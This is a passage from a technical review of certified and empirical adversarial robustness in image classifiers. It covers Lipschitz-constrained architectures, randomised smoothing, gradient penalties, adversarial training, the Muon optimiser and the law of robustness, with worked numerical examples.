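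LipNeXt keeps its weight matrices orthogonal by multiplying each one by a very small rotation at every training step, which takes less computation than rebuilding it from other parameters. It also replaces convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, with one-position shifts of some channels. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution on a single channel preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift, possibly with a change of sign. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, widening the network fourfold raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

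These radii are small. A radius of 36/255 is a Euclidean length of 0.14, while changing all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a length of 1.74. The certified accuracies are therefore not comparable with the 73.71% at the top of RobustBench, which is for maximum-norm attacks of size 8/255.

A fairer comparison uses the same norm. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, adversarially trained a WideResNet on CIFAR-10 without generated images. Its accuracy was 91.1% on clean images and 70.1% under Euclidean attacks of length 0.5. At the slightly smaller radius of 0.42 (108/255), the highest certified accuracy Hu and colleagues list without generated images is 49.0%, for an older network with a clean accuracy of 71.6%. A network's true robust accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack, so the true gap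 between these two networks is probably smaller than 21 points.

A certificate is also only as reliable as the program that computes it. The power method approaches the spectral norm from below, so stopping it early underestimates L and overstates the certified radius. Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code of one certification method. According to Brau and colleagues, 98.42% of MNIST test images were certified at a radius of 1.58 in one demonstration, although adversarial examples existed within that radius. They add that LipNeXt's low-precision arithmetic makes its guarantee depend on rounding errors during training.

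Randomised smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an input, gives a certificate without limiting the weights at all. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, and p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the top two classes in the vote, the certified radius is

(σ/2) × (Ψ⁻¹(p₁) − Ψ⁻¹(p₂))

where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability to the matching point on the standard normal curve. For σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.64. Brau and colleagues point out that this is a Lipschitz certificate too, because Ψ⁻¹ of each smoothed probability has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, whatever the underlying network. The vote requires many passes through the network, and the guarantee holds only with high probability.

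### Attention has no Lipschitz constant

The sensitivity of transformers is harder to bound because of *attention*, which combines parts of the input in a weighted average. The averaging weights depend on products of the inputs, so attention's sensitivity grows with the size of the inputs. Suppose an attention layer has three one-number inputs, 0, a and −a, and all its parameters are 1. The slope of the first output with respect to the first input is then (2a² + 1)/3. This is 67 for a = 10 and 6,667 for a = 100, so no single constant bounds the sensitivity for all inputs.

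Researchers have tried replacing the dot products in attention with squared distances, but the resulting bound on sensitivity gets worse for longer sequences. LipsFormer (2023) uses a scaled cosine similarity instead, and also changes the normalisation and residual connections. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with robustness certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and consider these designs more useful for stabilising training than for certification.

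### Can a Lipschitz-bounded network express enough?

In principle, a classifier can have both a small Lipschitz constant and high accuracy. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) prove that if points of different classes are more than c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c classifies them all correctly under any attack shorter than c/2. They report that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class, which would allow a radius of 2.29, about 16 times 36/255. Their function depends only on the distance to the nearest training points, so it would probably generalise badly.

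Their objection is to the way networks compute the constant. A ReLU network can write the absolute value |x| as relu(x) + relu(−x). The steepest slope is 1, but the product of the layers' norms is 2. (For attacks in the maximum norm, a layer's norm is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, which is 1 for the first layer and 2 for the second.)

Huster and colleagues prove that no other ReLU network does better. Along any line through the input space, the sizes of all the changes in the output's slope, plus the absolute slopes at both ends, add up to at most twice the product of the norms. This holds if one unit along the line changes the inputs by at most 1. For |x| the total is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, so the product is at least 2. A zigzag that switches between slopes of 1 and −1 ten times has a total of 22, so its product is at least 11 and its certified radius is at least 11 times too small.

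They extend the limit to Euclidean attacks by claiming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its maximum-norm counterpart. The first layer of their own example is a counterexample, with a spectral norm of 1.41 and a maximum-norm counterpart of 1. The objection still applies to Euclidean attacks, because Anil, Lucas and Grosse showed in 2019 that ReLU networks whose weight matrices have limited norms cannot represent the absolute value function at its full slope.

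Huster and colleagues also penalised the product of the norms in a small network trained on MNIST. Increasing the penalty enlarged the certified region at first, but further increases lowered clean accuracy and eventually stopped helping, even on the training data. The network was therefore underfitting, as the objection predicts.

Later architectures avoid the problem by changing the activation or the layer. Anil and colleagues replaced the ReLU with GroupSort, which preserves the slope because it only sorts small groups of values. They proved that such networks can approximate any function with the same Lipschitz constant, though the proof is for the maximum norm. *Residual* layers, which add a correction to their input, avoid the problem while keeping ordinary ReLUs. One design computes x − (2/‖θ‖²)·θᵀrelu(θx + b), which never increases the distance between two inputs. With θ = −1 and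 b = 0, it becomes x + 2relu(−x), which equals |x|. LipNeXt uses the absolute value as its activation.

Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025 that residual ReLU networks of this kind can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a bounded region. The known proofs cover only functions with a single output, while a classifier needs one output per class, and they do not show that training finds these functions. Still, LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 92.7% suggests that a Lipschitz limit no longer prevents good accuracy on CIFAR-10, at least with generated training data.

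### Penalising the gradient at the data

An input-gradient penalty measures sensitivity at each training example instead of bounding it everywhere. One forward and one backward pass give the derivative of the loss with respect to the input. Training adds the norm of this derivative to the loss, then differentiates the total with respect to the weights, which requires backpropagating through the first backward pass as well. Such a penalty further improved the robustness of Yadav and colleagues' kernel logistic regression.

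In a deep network, though, the gradient of the loss can be small for reasons unrelated to robustness. Suppose the correct class's score leads by 5 in a two-class problem, and the lead falls by 10 per unit of distance. The loss gradient is 10 times the probability of the wrong class, or 0.067. Doubling all the scores doubles the lead and its slope without moving the decision boundary, but the loss gradient falls to 0.0009 because the wrong class becomes much less likely.

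The gradient can also point in the wrong direction. Suppose one competing class trails by 3 and gains 1 per unit of distance in some direction, while another trails by 6 and gains 10 per unit in a perpendicular direction. The second class overtakes after a distance of 0.6 in its direction. But it starts with about a twentieth of the first class's probability, so the gradient points mostly towards the first class, and an attack along the gradient needs a length of 1.35. An attack that recomputes the gradient as it moves can turn towards the second class.

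Roth and colleagues say this is why input-gradient penalties, and adversarial training with single-step attacks, protect poorly against multi-step attacks. They show that strong attacks align closely with the direction in which the network stretches its input most, and that one pass usually doesn't find that direction. But they did not train a network with an input-gradient penalty, so the experiment supports their explanation only indirectly.

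Even an accurate gradient describes a network's sensitivity at only one point. Roth and colleagues found that the sensitivity of ordinarily trained networks rose sharply with distance from the test images, while that of adversarially trained networks stayed low up to about the attack radius used in training. Protecting the whole perturbation ball requires training to account for points away from its centre.

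### Adversarial training as a penalty

When a small δ is added to the input x, a network's outputs are approximately f(x) + J(x)δ, where the *Jacobian* J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of each output with respect to each input. The (p, q) *operator norm* of J(x) is the largest q-norm of J(x)v over all v with a p-norm of 1. This is the spectral norm when both norms are Euclidean. For a linear model with one score, J(x) is w and the operator norm is ‖w‖_*, the penalty in the linear theorems.

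Roth and colleagues consider adversarial training that minimises the clean loss plus λ times the largest change in the outputs:

loss(x) + λ × [ max over ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε of ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖_q ]

If no ReLU switches on or off within the ball, the change in the outputs is exactly J(x)δ, and the second term becomes λε times the operator norm of J(x). Adversarial training then adds a penalty whose strength is proportional to the attack radius, much as in the linear case, except that the penalty depends on the data because J(x) varies with x.

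Their theorem also states that the two training algorithms take the same steps. It requires that

- the whole perturbation ball lies within one linear piece of the network;
- the attack measures the change in the outputs with a q-norm, instead of using the usual classification loss;
- p and q are each 1, 2 or infinity;
- the attack's step size goes to infinity, so that each step depends only on the latest direction. For Euclidean norms this turns the attack into the power method.

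The first condition is the most restrictive, since it assumes that the network is linear everywhere the attacker can reach. Without it, the worst perturbation again has no general formula. Roth and colleagues argue that the match remains good as long as the Jacobian changes little, and they measured nearly linear behaviour within the training radius. But they measured it in networks already trained for robustness, so the result does not show that the approximation holds early in training.

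In Roth and colleagues' experiments, the data-dependent penalty and adversarial training gave equally robust networks, both far more robust than ordinary training. Clean accuracy was 84.6% with the spectral version of the penalty, 83.6% with adversarial training against Euclidean attacks of length 1.75, and 93.5% with ordinary training. The first two results are close partly because the two methods are implemented similarly. For numerical stability, they recommend penalising the squared difference between the outputs at x and at x + εv, where v is the most sensitive direction, and they also set ε to 1.75. This penalty evaluates the network on perturbed inputs, as adversarial training does, and takes the same amount of computation.

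The experiments therefore show that it matters where a penalty measures sensitivity, but they do not offer an alternative to adversarial training that needs less computation. The leading CIFAR-10 result in adversarial training, about 74% robust accuracy, took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Its developers, cited by Brau and colleagues, project that reaching a plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations.

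### An optimiser that limits spectral growth

An optimiser can also affect spectral norms without any penalty on them. Muon replaces the update to each weight matrix with an approximately orthogonal one, whose singular values are all about 1. Yan and colleagues prove that, ignoring approximation errors, Muon with weight decay λ never lets a layer's spectral norm exceed the larger of its starting value and 1/λ. This resembles the limit on individual weights that *Cautious Weight Decay* describes for AdamW.

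The limit is far too loose to certify anything. Yan and colleagues used λ = 0.0005 on CIFAR-10, which allows a spectral norm of 2,000 in every layer. They say themselves that Muon doesn't always give smaller spectral norms than ordinary gradient descent. The accuracies under maximum-norm attacks of 8/255, after training against such attacks, are also mixed (in per cent, at each run's best checkpoint):

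| Network | Gradient descent | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8 | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 44.1 | 42.5 | 46.7 |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 41.1 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| ViT-B, a vision transformer | 31.0 | 12.1 | 30.4 |
| ViT-L, a larger one | 34.3 | 12.9 | 31.8 |

On ImageNet, after training against two kinds of attack, networks optimised with gradient descent kept 22.2% accuracy under maximum-norm attacks, compared with 19.0% for Muon. Muon clearly beats AdamW here, but if its control of spectral norms were the main cause of robustness, it should also beat gradient descent more consistently.

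### Smooth fits need more parameters

A penalty cannot make a network arbitrarily smooth if the network must also fit noisy labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that fitting the data smoothly takes about d times as many parameters as just fitting it, where d is the input dimension. For n data points and p parameters, any model that fits the data more closely than the noise level has a Lipschitz constant of at least about √(nd/p).

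The theorem assumes that the model's output varies smoothly with its parameters and that the weights are not enormous. It also assumes that the data satisfy *isoperimetry*, which makes every smooth function nearly constant over most of the data. High-dimensional normal data have this property, for example. The formula then follows from a counting argument. A single function with Lipschitz constant L has only about an exp(−nd/L²) chance of matching the noise in n labels. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinct functions, so one of them is likely to match only if p is at least about nd/L².

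For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each, and ignoring constant factors, a network with 50,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 55. The minimum falls to 10 with 1.5 million parameters and to 1 with 154 million. Real images probably vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways, which would lower these figures. For arbitrary data, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves only a minimum of about √(n/p), so a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough for a low Lipschitz constant.

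More parameters make a smooth fit possible, but training may still produce a different one. The law also concerns the steepest slope anywhere, while robustness depends on the slope near the data. A model that doesn't fit the noise can be smooth with far fewer parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke left open how their law relates to robustness on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) approaches this question by measuring the complexity of the set of possible losses under attack. For arbitrary data, the paper recovers an earlier lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, proportional to n^(1/d). For CIFAR-10 this factor is 50,000^(1/3,072), or about 1.004, so it makes no practical difference. When only functions with a small loss are considered, the bound also depends on the attack radius.

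A simpler step in the proof is more informative. An attack of length ρ changes the output by at most Lρ, so the mean squared error on attacked training data is at most (√(clean training error) + Lρ)². On new data, the error cannot fall below the variance of the noise. With a noise variance of 0.25, a clean training error of 0.01, L = 1 and ρ = 0.1, the error under attack is at most 0.04 on the training data but at least 0.25 on new data. The guaranteed gap between these two errors is larger for a smoother model, because it can fit the noise and still resist attacks on the training points.
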